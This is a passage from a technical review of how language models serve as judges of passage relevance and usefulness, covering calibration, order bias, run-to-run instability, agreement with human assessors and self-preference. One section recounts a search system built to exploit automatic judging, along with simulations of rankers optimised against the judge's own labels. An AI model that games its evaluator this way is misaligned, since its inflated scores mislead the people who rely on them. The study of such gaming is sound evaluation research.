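The gap between the stated and actual figures, averaged equally over the five ranges, was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for probabilities the model gave when asked. Most of the token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8, where the gap averaged about a third, so averaging over pairs instead would give them a larger gap.

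The probabilities the judge gave when asked were informative mainly at the extremes. Between 0.2 and 0.8, a higher probability didn't reliably mean that A was more likely to be better. Landesberg doesn't name the judge used for this comparison. The main tests used GPT-5, but *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists GPT-5 among the models that don't provide token probabilities.

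Many of the larger commercial models don't provide token probabilities, so asking the model is the only option. Anthropic has never provided them for its Claude models, and Google stopped with Gemini 3.0 Pro. OpenAI provided them for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only in some configurations, and for at most five candidate tokens at a time, down from 20. A team that weights grades by token probability, as Schimanski and colleagues did, may have to change its method when it changes models.

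### Tests of larger models

Hsiao also ran the most direct test of large judges. In 2,700 examples, ten leading models, the newest from early 2026, answered true or false to whether a source document supported a claim, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. In a second version of the prompt, Hsiao warned the judges that they had been consistently overconfident and had them argue for both answers before deciding. The table shows the calibration error for five of the models.

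| Model | Basic prompt | With warning and debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 11.2% |

The second prompt reduced the error for all ten models. It slightly lowered the accuracy of the five older models but slightly raised it for four of the five newer ones. Newer models weren't better calibrated, though. GPT-5.4 had a larger error than GPT-4o with either prompt, and Sonnet 4.6 had a larger error than Sonnet 4.5.

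Nearly all of the improvement came from the warning. On its own, it reduced the newer models' error by an average of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 3.1 points for the warning and debate together. The warning is the same whether or not the judge is overconfident, so it could make an underconfident judge worse. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a multiple-choice test, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, even though it had the best calibration. Two models in that test were better calibrated than the human tester, and newer models again weren't always better than older ones.

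Confidence can be well calibrated and still add little to the verdict. Hsiao also looked for the confidence cutoff that best separated true claims from false ones, giving equal weight to errors on each. With the second prompt, the best cutoff was hardly more accurate than the newer models' own true/false answers. A team that cares more about missed evidence could still set a lower confidence cutoff.

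*Judging with Personality and Confidence* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adds some evidence from relevance grading. It tested models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on the same two TREC collections. The models gave each passage a grade and a confidence under eleven prompts, ten of which described a personality. Grades under the disagreeable prompt matched the assessors' grades best overall. For GPT-4o mini on the 2019 collection, that prompt raised Cohen's kappa from 0.25 to 0.28 when the model reasoned first.

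The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict the assessors' grades in a third collection, using all eleven grades and confidences as inputs. It did better than the best single personality. Removing the confidences made it worse, so they add some information beyond the grades, but this method needs eleven calls per passage and labelled examples.

### Reading the model's internal states

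While a language model writes its verdict, it computes long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) used these numbers to estimate whether the verdict was right. The method, called a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers chose the weights using thousands of verdicts they already knew to be right or wrong.

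The study tested eight open judges, with 8 to 109 billion parameters, on pairs of chatbot answers. On questions with checkable answers, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge had a calibration error of 0.131 with stated confidence and 0.025 with the probe. On a new, difficult set of questions, the probe reduced the error from 0.145 to 0.077. On an easier set, however, the probes were too cautious, and all eight judges had a larger error with the probe than with stated confidence.

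The probes were much worse at picking out the wrong verdicts. On the difficult set, their AUROC for telling right verdicts from wrong ones was 0.52 to 0.71, depending on the judge, where guessing would give 0.5. Stated confidence scored 0.47 to 0.69. Even a perfectly calibrated judge may give no sign of which verdicts are wrong. If it is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every verdict, a person rechecking its work can't use that confidence to decide which verdicts to check first.

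Probes require access to the model's internal states, so they work only with open models. OCBC could use one because it runs open models on its own machines. It would first need to label its own verdicts, and might have to retrain the probe if it changed models.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

A team can also convert the judge's scores to match people's without changing the judge. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 ways of doing this for ratings of chatbot answers, summaries and other model-written text. The judges included two large models, GPT-5 and Kimi K3. The best method overall, quantile matching, replaces each judge score with the human score at the same percentile.

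Suppose the judge gives 30% of the labelled passages a 0 and another 40% a 1, while analysts give 70% a 0. The method matches the lowest 70% of the judge's scores, which are 0s and 1s, to the lowest 70% of the analysts' scores, which are all 0s, so it changes all the judge's 1s to 0s.

On a five-point scale, quantile matching reduced the typical error by 31%, to about half a point, but didn't improve the order of the scores. Pooled across methods, their rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.494 before and after correction. Most of these methods can't move a low-scoring item above a high-scoring one. Landesberg found the same limit when using corrected scores to choose the best of several answers. A similar correction raised the overall correlation with the reference labels by about 23% but left the choices almost unchanged.

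For a passage filter, quantile matching changes the scores but does not reorder the passages. It can also remove a useful cutoff. If the judge in the example gave a vaguely worded footnote a 1, the correction moves it to 0 along with the boilerplate, and the team can no longer keep the footnote while discarding the boilerplate. Quantile matching also does not turn scores into probabilities. After correction, a judge that graded at random would have the right share of each grade, but its grades would still be useless.

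The correction needs few labels. Stopping after 200 examples did about as well as using all of them, and stopping after 100 was only about 2% worse. However, none of the methods worked well on the one dataset that had a separate scoring guide for each item. They may also struggle in document analysis, where each query can have its own standard of usefulness. A team that only wants to choose a threshold could use its 100 or 200 labels to do so directly and skip the correction.

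### Choosing the scale

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o, rate the same 150 items on three scales. The items came from six tasks, such as judging whether two sentences have the same meaning or whether a text is toxic. They measured agreement between the average human score and the average model score, where 1 means the scores are identical. Agreement was 0.853 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.840 from 0 to 100 and 0.805 from 0 to 10.

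These differences are small, and the best scale was 0 to 100 for sentence similarity but 0 to 10 for chatbot answers. The students also changed scales along with the models and agreed with each other least on 0 to 10, so part of the effect may come from the students. The choice of model mattered more than the scale. On the 0 to 5 scale, agreement with people was 0.816 for GPT-4o and 0.596 for Mistral 7B.

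A finer scale offers more thresholds, but fewer than its number of points suggests. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 for scores from 0 to 100, the model used only about 20 different values, and two answers to the same question got the same score 67% of the time.

Teams also can't convert a threshold from one scale to another by arithmetic. Li and colleagues rescaled each model's scores to the same range and measured how closely they agreed across the three scales. Average agreement was about 0.95 for toxicity but only 0.74 for chatbot answers, where the standard is more subjective. If a bank moves from a scale of 0 to 5 to one of 0 to 100, the equivalent of its old threshold of 3 may not be 60.

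## Experiments on order effects and repeated scoring

The order of items in a prompt can affect a judge's score even when it scores one passage alone. The prompt lists the possible grades and the judge picks one, as in a multiple-choice question, and some judges tend to pick grades in certain positions in the list. Order also matters when a prompt contains several criteria or several passages. Scores can also change when an identical prompt is repeated.

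### The order of the grades

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared ascending, descending and random lists of grades. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) rotated the list of grades to find out which positions in the list judges prefer. Six open models graded chatbot answers, stories and news summaries from four datasets on a scale of 1 to 5. Each model graded every item ten times, with the grades listed in a different order each time. Five orders were rotations of 1 to 5 (such as 2, 3, 4, 5, 1) and five were rotations of 5 to 1, so each grade appeared twice in each position. A judge that ignored order would choose each position 20% of the time, whatever grades it gave.

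These are the results for SummEval, the set of news summaries:

| Judge | Chose the first option | Chose the last option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

The percentages understate how many grades depended on order. If Gemma-3-27B had given an item the same grade in all ten orders, it would have chosen the first place in exactly two of them, or 20%. It chose the first place only 11.5% of the time overall, so at most 57.5% of the items (11.5 / 20) could have received the same grade in every order. At least 42.5% therefore got different grades in different orders.

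Many usefulness prompts list grades from lowest to highest, so a preference for the last option should raise scores and a preference for the first should lower them.

The bias was usually smallest with three or five grades and larger with two or nine. With two grades, Gemma-3-27B chose its favoured position about 59% of the time, averaged over the datasets. Using a yes/no question, which helps measure calibration, therefore doesn't remove the order effect.

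Most changes to the prompt didn't help much. Telling the judge to ignore the order reduced order bias by only 1%, and asking for a step-by-step check reduced it by 8%. Describing the grades in prose instead of a list increased it by 21%. Adding worked reference points for both ends of the scale helped most, reducing the bias by about a third.

Xu and colleagues didn't test the leading commercial models. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues, 2026) tested some of them, but for a different order effect, the position of a sentence within a document. The judges rated, from 0 to 100, how similar in meaning two documents were that differed by one altered sentence. GPT-4o and Gemma 4 deducted up to 5.3 and 6.0 points more, respectively, when that sentence was in the first half of the document. For the other five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 5 Sonnet,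 the difference was about one point at most. If usefulness scores behave the same way, an older judge might grade a passage differently depending on whether the key sentence comes first or last.

### Several criteria in one prompt

A team can make fewer calls by asking for relevance, supporting evidence and usefulness in one prompt, but the order of the criteria then becomes a second source of bias. Xu and colleagues had the models grade stories on six criteria and summaries on four, and rotated the order of the criteria. In 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, the score depended significantly on the criterion's position in the list. The average gap between a criterion's scores in its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions was 0.21 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset. The largest gap was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B.

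Such a shift can matter a great deal near a threshold. In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 passages were useful, and the low threshold kept 45 of them. Suppose that scores run from 1 to 5 and can be fractional, that the low threshold is 2.8 and the high one 3.4, and that the scores of the 15 useful and 152 useless passages between the thresholds are spread evenly.

Suppose someone then moves the usefulness question from first to last in the prompt, and every score falls by 0.2. Passages that had scored between 2.8 and 3.0 now miss the low threshold. This removes 5 useful passages and about 51 useless ones, and recall drops from 90% to 80%. If the scores fell by 0.4, recall would drop to 70%.

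A uniform shift in scores does no harm if the team set its threshold with the same prompt. If the team later changes the order, it needs a new threshold, just as it would after changing the model.

Schimanski and colleagues found that asking about relevance and usefulness together made almost no difference to accuracy, but they didn't report whether reversing the two questions changed the results. Asking each question in a separate call avoids order effects between criteria, but it can also change the scores. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), three OpenAI models scored a description of a business venture on ten criteria, either all together or one at a time. Many of the scores differed significantly between the two methods, although most differences were small to moderate. A team that splits its prompt into separate calls should therefore reset its threshold.

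### Lists of passages

In a listwise prompt, the judge may overlook a useful passage because of its position in the list. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, put a relevant passage in each of 20 positions in turn. Existing ranking models did worse when the relevant passage came later in the list.

Qiao and colleagues offer two explanations for why models favour passages placed early in a list. First, the models' architecture tends to give the earliest tokens extra weight even when they carry little meaning. Second, the training lists came from a search engine that had already put most of the relevant passages near the top, so a model could learn to favour early positions.

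They changed the training to correct for this. They rearranged the lists so that each passage appeared in many places, then measured how often an existing model moved passages from each place in the input to each place in the ranking. In training, they gave less weight to common moves and more to rare ones. The table shows the average nDCG over ten datasets, on a scale from 0 to 100, for models with 7 billion parameters.

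| Training method | Passages in search order | Passages shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Original lists | 50.2 | 40.3 |
| Randomly shuffled lists | 51.6 | 49.8 |
| Each passage in many places | 51.9 | 51.9 |
| Many places, plus weighting | 52.4 | 52.0 |

All four models have the same architecture, so the skewed training data seems to account for most of the ten-point drop in the first row. Weighting added little once the lists were balanced. The final corrected model did worse than some existing ones when the relevant passage was among the first three or four. Qiao and colleagues tested only lists of 20, and the method requires a model that the team can retrain.

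*Learning from Emptiness* (2026) describes a way to correct position bias without repeated runs. The method gives the model empty passages to measure its preference for each position, then adjusts the ranking to offset that preference. This improved nDCG by more than 10 points where the bias was strong.

A judge can also give each passage in a list its own grade, which is needed to apply a threshold. *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (Korikov, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three collections, including passages from a legal technology company's own documents. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Amazon Nova Pro, all now old models. With 90 passages in one prompt, the judges could hardly tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones near the end of the list. With 30, they were much more consistent.

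The next table gives GPT-4o's results on the legal passages, with 90 candidates for each query. The score measures average precision across all levels of recall, from 0 to 100.

| Passages per call | Graded once | Average of 15 grades | Calls for 15 grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 29 | 1,350 |
| 30, reshuffled each time | 20 | 36 | 45 |
| 90, reshuffled each time | 14 | 29 | 15 |

Scoring passages in groups of 30 worked best and took far fewer calls than scoring them one at a time. Computation falls by less than the number of calls, because each of the 45 calls contains 30 passages and the model still reads every passage 15 times. The reduction comes mainly from not repeating the instructions.

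A threshold set for passages graded one at a time can also fail when a model grades them as a group. When the passages stayed in search order, Claude 3 Sonnet and Nova Pro usually gave them much lower grades in a full list than alone, except for those at the very front. The threshold would then drop many useful passages.

### Even exposure and consistent rankings

Even if a correction gives every list position an equal chance of reaching the top of the ranking, the ranking can still change whenever the passages are reordered. For example, a judge that ranked passages at random would treat all positions equally but would not give a stable ranking.

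*Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) found a real case of this in film and book recommendations. Three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters ranked the same 25 items presented in 20 different orders. The table shows the average rank correlation between the resulting rankings.

| Method | Runs of the model per list | Agreement between rankings |
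|---|---|---|
| Rank the list once | 1 | 0.58–0.70 |
| Combine three shuffled orders | 3 | 0.72–0.80 |
| Pick the best item, remove it, reshuffle and repeat | 25 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Correct for measured position effects | up to 10 | 0.06–0.12 |

The last method made exposure more even than a single ranking did, at least in the setting where the researchers measured it. It also put a relevant item in the top five more often than any other method. But its rankings barely agreed with each other, and a team that checked only exposure and top-five results would miss this instability.

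These results concern recommendation, where many items may suit a user about equally well. Passage rankings could be more stable when one passage clearly answers the query. The same researchers' *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) describes a way for the model to process the list so that order has almost no effect and a single run is enough. They tested this on recommendations too.

### Swapping two texts

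A pairwise judge can compare two texts in both orders with one extra call. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) did this with summaries of news articles in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. When the four judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed their choice in 24% to 53% of pairs, similar to the range Yu and colleagues found for web-search judgments.

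Position bias depended on where the article appeared. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of pairs, and whichever came second for 1%. When the article came last, those figures were 7% and 26%. The summary next to the article was favoured in seven of eight combinations of judge and layout. Moving the query in a prompt that compares passages might have a similar effect, but this study didn't test that.

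Allowing the judge to call a tie often increased disagreement between the two orders when used alone, because many verdicts then changed between a tie and a winner. When Zarei and colleagues also had the judge analyse each summary in writing before comparing them on four criteria, the two changes together reduced disagreement by 44% to 65%. But the judge then named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons and called a tie both times in 51% to 67%, which limits its use for choosing between two passages.

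### Running the same prompt twice

Many teams fix the model version and set its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, but verdicts can still change between runs. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, ran GPT-4.1 three times with these settings on 500 pairs of chatbot answers. The outcome (a win for either answer, or a tie) changed between runs in 21% of pairs. The changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out, so the overall score varied by only about one point in 100.

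*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) found that verdicts changed less often when four judges each repeated them ten times at temperature zero. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. Yorke's figure may be higher because the two sets of answers in that study were almost evenly matched, whereas Ayyagari compared recent models with a 2023 version of GPT-4.

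Ayyagari suggests several causes without testing them. Computers round when they add long lists of numbers, so the total depends slightly on the order of addition. That order can change with the number of requests a server handles together. Some models also send text through different parts of the network depending on which other requests are processed with it.

The evidence is more reassuring for grades given to single texts. In *ListQA* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B graded each answer from three models five times at a temperature of 0.7, which allows some randomness, and gave 86% to 90% of the answers the same score every time. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found low self-agreement in older models. Newer ones such as Qwen 3 did better but often still fell short of the usual standards for reliability.

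Repeated scoring changes close calls most often. In Yorke's test, rerunning the prompt changed 43% of the outcomes that had been exact ties, but only 4% to 6% of those with a strong preference. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev, a model that gives the probability that an answer meets a criterion. Over five runs on one set of answers, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once, all on answers whose average probability was within 0.1 of the 0.5 cutoff. A team could therefore rerun only the passages that score near its threshold, though it would miss a few clearer cases that would also have changed.

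Asking a judge for a verdict without reasoning makes repeated runs agree more. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two small judges gave their most repeatable verdicts this way. In Yorke's test, only 2% to 7% of outcomes changed between runs when the prompts asked for no reasoning, but the share of ties rose from 19% to 44%, so some of the extra stability came from the judge distinguishing between answers less often. Repeatability alone therefore doesn't show that a filter can identify useful passages, since a filter that gave every passage a 1 would be perfectly repeatable.

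### Combining several scores

Repeated runs can catch more useful passages, depending on how the team combines the results. Suppose a vaguely worded but useful footnote has a 60% chance of passing the threshold on each run, and a piece of useless boilerplate has a 10% chance. If the runs are independent, three runs give these chances of keeping each passage:

| Rule | Useful footnote | Useless boilerplate |
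|---|---|---|
| One run only | 60% | 10% |
| Keep if at least two of three runs pass it | 65% | 3% |
| Keep if any of three runs passes it | 94% | 27% |

A majority vote across runs mainly removes false alarms. Keeping any passage that passes at least once works like a lower threshold, and suits a team for which a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Repeated scoring helps less if the runs tend to repeat the same mistake, as they usually do at temperature zero.

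Repeating one prompt leaves any order bias in place. Xu and colleagues measured how much of the improvement in agreement with people came from varying the order of the grades. Ten runs with the same order gave only 8% of the improvement achieved with ten different orders. Three different orders gave about two-thirds of it, and five gave about 85%. Random orders worked as well as balanced ones.

Averaging over ten orders raised agreement with people mainly for judges with a strong bias. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation with human ratings of the summaries rose by 0.083, compared with 0.018 for the nearly unbiased GPT-OSS-120B. Gemma-3-12B also had a clear bias when grading stories, but averaging didn't raise its correlation at all.

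A judge with no overall preference for a position can still grade individual texts differently when their order changes. When Xu and colleagues used averaged scores instead of scores from one fixed order, GPT-OSS-120B's choice of the best of four texts changed for 21% to 38% of prompts. Some of these changes may only have broken ties, since an average can separate two texts that both got a 4. Averaging is also useful for a filter because it allows more thresholds. On a scale from 0 to 2, averaging three grades gives seven possible scores instead of three.

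Running the prompt in three orders triples the number of calls. Huotala and colleagues paid about $37 for 1,400 abstracts with their most expensive model, so three orders would cost about $111. If the prompt has three criteria, scoring each one in a separate call takes about as many calls as running the combined prompt in three orders, and it removes the effect of criterion order entirely.

Averaging repeated scores makes the result more precise, but it can't correct a judge that is too strict or too generous in every order. In a test of essay grading, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that nine of twelve judges were consistent enough with a single score. But on three of four sets of essays, even the best judge's errors were larger than the typical difference between two trained human raters.

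## Judges compared with human assessors, and the problem of self-preference

Search researchers often compare model judges with human assessors because they hope to test search engines without paying people to label passages. Many of their results look better than those from company reports and audit rules, in large part because the researchers often measure how well a judge ranks whole search systems rather than how well it labels single passages.

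### Two levels of agreement

For single passages, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which compares the judge's labels with the assessors' one by one. To measure agreement on whole systems, researchers score a group of search systems twice, once with each set of labels, and compare the two rankings. Kendall's tau counts how many pairs of systems come in the same order in both:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

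Tau is 1 for identical rankings, 0 if half the pairs are reversed and −1 if all of them are. Ten systems make 45 pairs, so if four are reversed, tau is (41 − 4) / 45, or 0.82.

A language model judge can rank search systems much as human assessors do (high tau) yet agree poorly with them on individual labels (low kappa). In *Judging the Judges*, Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025) published 42 sets of model-made labels for the same 4,423 query-passage pairs. Eight teams had produced them for the 2024 LLMJudge competition, using models from small open ones to GPT-4o. Kappa with the TREC assessors ranged from 0.06 to 0.29. When the researchers used the labels to rank the search systems in a TREC contest, tau ranged from 0.83 to 0.95.

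Grades ran from 0 to 3, and a 2 meant that the passage at least partly answered the query, which is close to usefulness. The published counts and kappas are enough to calculate how four of the judges would have done as filters with a threshold of 2:

| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on older TREC labels | 0.18 | 0.95 | 30% | 53% |
| Llama 3 8B, grading four criteria first | 0.18 | 0.95 | 87% | 39% |
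| GPT-3.5 Turbo, simple prompt | 0.08 | 0.92 | 54% | 46% |
| GPT-4o, UMBRELA prompt | 0.29 | 0.90 | 46% | 64% |

The two Llama judges have the same kappa and tau, but if used as filters, one would lose 70% of the relevant passages and the other 13%. The one that would lose 70% had the highest tau of all 42 judges. It gave the top grade to 17 passages, while the assessors gave that grade to 377. A team that chose its filter by tau could therefore pick one of the worst for recall.

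Chen and colleagues (2026) found that agreement on this collection was still modest. With their standard prompts, kappa was about 0.31 for GPT-4o and 0.28 for DeepSeek-V3, close to the best result in the competition.

### Why averaging hides errors

A search system's score is an average over many queries, so a judge's errors partly cancel out. Suppose system A returns five useful passages in its top ten and system B returns four. A judge that accepts 60% of useful passages and 20% of useless ones will count, on average, 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.2 = 4.0 useful passages for A and 4 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.2 = 3.6 for B. On a single query, A gets the higher count only 48% of the time. Over 100 such queries, A has the higher average about 98% of the time, provided the errors are independent. Inflated grades also have little effect on the ranking if they raise every system's score by a similar amount.

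A filter doesn't benefit from this averaging. The judge in the example drops 40% of useful passages however many queries it handles, and good results on inventories don't restore a dropped footnote about a guarantee. In high-stakes document analysis, the figures that matter are therefore those for single passages, especially recall.

In early tests reported in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 agreed with human assessors on 90% of the irrelevant documents in one collection but only 50% of the relevant ones. On a different collection, GPT-3.5's labels ranked search systems in a similar order to human labels (Kendall's tau of 0.86).

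A stronger model had the same weakness, but to a lesser degree. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023) tested the approach behind the labels used for the Bing search engine. With one of the prompts, assessors agreed with 94% of the model's "relevant" labels but only 68% of its "not relevant" ones. The model labeled 44% of the documents not relevant, so using it as a filter would have removed about 21% of the relevant documents.

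### The case for replacing assessors

UMBRELA is an open-source version of Microsoft's method that normally runs on GPT-4o. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) found that it worked about as well with DeepSeek V3, slightly worse with Llama 3.3 70B, and worse still with smaller models. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports kappas of 0.42 to 0.50 for UMBRELA's yes/no labels on five TREC collections, and taus of 0.85 to 0.95 for one standard measure of search quality.

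The organisers of TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation ranked 75 search systems using UMBRELA's labels and again using their own assessors' labels. The two rankings had a tau of 0.89, and the organisers concluded that UMBRELA's labels could replace fully manual ones for ranking systems. They also tried having UMBRELA select passages for people to judge, and having people correct its labels, but neither brought the ranking closer to the manual one.

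The savings would be large, since a typical TREC track needs about six contractors for two to four weeks. An older argument for accepting imperfect labels also comes from Ellen Voorhees, who showed in 1998 that assessors often disagree about relevance, but that their disagreements hardly change how the systems rank.

### The case against

*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) reanalysed the 2024 results. Some of the 75 systems were so poor that any reasonable judge would rank them low, which raises tau. Among the top 20, tau fell to 0.51, meaning that UMBRELA and the assessors disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs. Researchers most need agreement on these top systems because they mostly want to compare new systems with the best existing ones.

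The top systems may have been too close for anyone to rank reliably. People had judged only 27 queries, and a second group of human assessors might also have changed the order. But *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2024) reports the same weakness outside this track. Model-made labels ranked top systems unfairly there too, and they often indicated statistically significant differences where human labels did not.

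Clarke's team had also entered a system designed to exploit automatic judging. It pooled the results of 15 searches, used GPT-4o to grade them, and then used a model to compare the best ones in pairs. The system ranked fifth under UMBRELA's labels but 28th under the assessors' labels.

This can happen without any intent to manipulate, because a language model that grades passages is also a good way to rank them. Clarke and Dietz simulated every team using UMBRELA's labels to reorder its results. When the same labels were used for evaluation, tau fell to 0.44 among the top 20 and was −0.40 among the top five. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 on UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 on the assessors'. This is a worst case, since the ranker and the judge used identical labels.

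Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argues more generally that no system can score higher than the answer key. If a new search system finds a relevant passage that the judge wrongly rejected, the evaluation counts the find as a mistake. A newer, better model may therefore look worse than the old one that produced the labels. Ian Soboroff works at the US standards institute that runs TREC, and is also listed as an author of the 2024 study that favoured UMBRELA.

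Soboroff accepts that human labels also set a ceiling, but he considers it appropriate because search engines serve people, whereas the model that produces the labels is often also part of the systems being tested. He makes an exception for a judge with information those systems lack, such as one fine-tuned on human labels for the same queries. He also suggests using models to look for careless mistakes by human assessors.

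Neither objection rules out using a model as a filter. Soboroff says that anyone who trusted a model to assess relevance would simply use it as the search system, and a passage filter uses the model in this way. In Clarke and Dietz's simulation, reordering results with UMBRELA's labels consistently improved them according to the human assessors. The problem arises when a bank uses the same model, or a similar one, to measure how well its filter works.

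TREC still used human assessors to judge relevance in 2025 and made automatic judging a separate task for competitors, according to Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*. GPT-4.1 and its smallest version helped set the criteria by splitting each long query into short subtopics, which people then checked and edited. Assessors graded passages by how many subtopics each one covered.

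### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text written, or items chosen, by itself or by similar models. One proposed explanation involves perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = 1 / (typical probability the model gives each token),

where "typical" means the geometric mean. If the typical probability is 0.5, perplexity is 2, and if it is 0.1, perplexity is 10. Models usually write tokens they consider probable, so a model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model. On this explanation, a judge gives higher scores to any text it finds predictable, whoever wrote it, and its own text benefits most.

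If that is right, the bias could matter even when people wrote every passage. A judge might underrate a footnote in unusual legal wording and overrate standard boilerplate. Zhang and colleagues' study of model-specific usefulness offers some indirect support. The passages that helped a model tended to have wording the model could easily predict, but the study measured their effect on answers, not bias in scores.

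A judge can also favour a model's choices rather than its writing. Meng and colleagues had eight search-ranking models from three families judge their own rankings and each other's. Each judge rated its own ranking highest, then those of other models in its family, then the rest.

A model's preference for its own ranking is largely automatic. If it labels every passage above a certain score as relevant, those passages will all be at the top of its ranking. This doesn't explain its preference for rankings by other models in the same family, which suggests that related models make similar mistakes.

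### A test with rankings made from human labels

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested whether judges favour rankings made by language models. They had seven model-based rankers reorder the top 100 keyword-search results for each query in two TREC collections. They also made six rankings from the assessors' labels. One was the best possible order, and the other five had deliberate errors, such as swapping the first result with the last. Four Gemini models then judged the passages with the UMBRELA prompt.

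The table gives nDCG scores on the 2019 collection, first with the assessors' labels and then with those of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the newest and largest judge.

| Ranking | Assessors | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| RankT5, a small trained ranker | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Human labels, first and last swapped | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Human labels, best order | 0.89 | 0.86 |

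The best order scored about 0.15 higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash's ranking with the assessors' labels, but 0.08 lower with Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels. Balog and colleagues call this a clear and substantial bias in favour of model-based rankers.

A ranking made from human labels is bound to do well when scored on those labels, much as a model's ranking does well on its own. Keyword search, which uses no language model, also gained about 0.2 when Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge. The model-based rankers gained as much, though they had less room to improve. The reversal is therefore mainly evidence that the judge and the rankers differ from the assessors in similar ways, and weaker evidence that the judge scores a ranking higher because a model produced it.

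Gemini judges may also favour other models in the Gemini family. On the 2020 collection, Gemini 1.5 Flash's ranking scored slightly lower than that of FLAN-UL2, an open model from Google, when judged by the human assessors (0.699 against 0.718), but the difference was not significant. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, Flash scored significantly higher than FLAN-UL2 (0.933 against 0.917).

The test also shows that tau depends heavily on which systems researchers include. On the 2019 collection, Gemini 1.5 Pro's tau with the assessors was only 0.08 across all 14 rankings, although its kappa for yes/no labels was a respectable 0.46. Across the six rankings made from human labels alone, tau was 0.60.

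### Text written by AI

To test whether judges favour AI-written text, Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs, split equally across relevance grades. Gemini 1.5 Pro then graded the originals and the rewrites. The rewrites got slightly more low grades than the originals. When the researchers replaced the passages in the best possible ranking with rewrites, its score went from 0.883 to 0.868 on one collection and from 0.818 to 0.825 on the other. Neither change was significant.

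This result counts against a strong preference for AI-written text, even within one model family. It also fits poorly with the perplexity explanation, because rewriting probably made the passages more predictable. However, the researchers didn't measure perplexity. They also tested only one pair of models, and a rewrite keeps most of the original content. A judge might still favour its own text when grading style or general quality.

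A judge that scores a company's annual report is usually not grading its own output, but some company text now comes from models. Balog and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 24% of corporate press releases showed signs of AI assistance by late 2024. A system could also introduce self-preference by having one model summarise passages before another scores them. Scoring the original text avoids this.

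### Shared errors in a chain of models

A bigger risk in document analysis arises when related models retrieve, filter and score the passages and then write the answer. If the models share a weakness, such as underrating vague legal wording, each step may miss the same footnotes.

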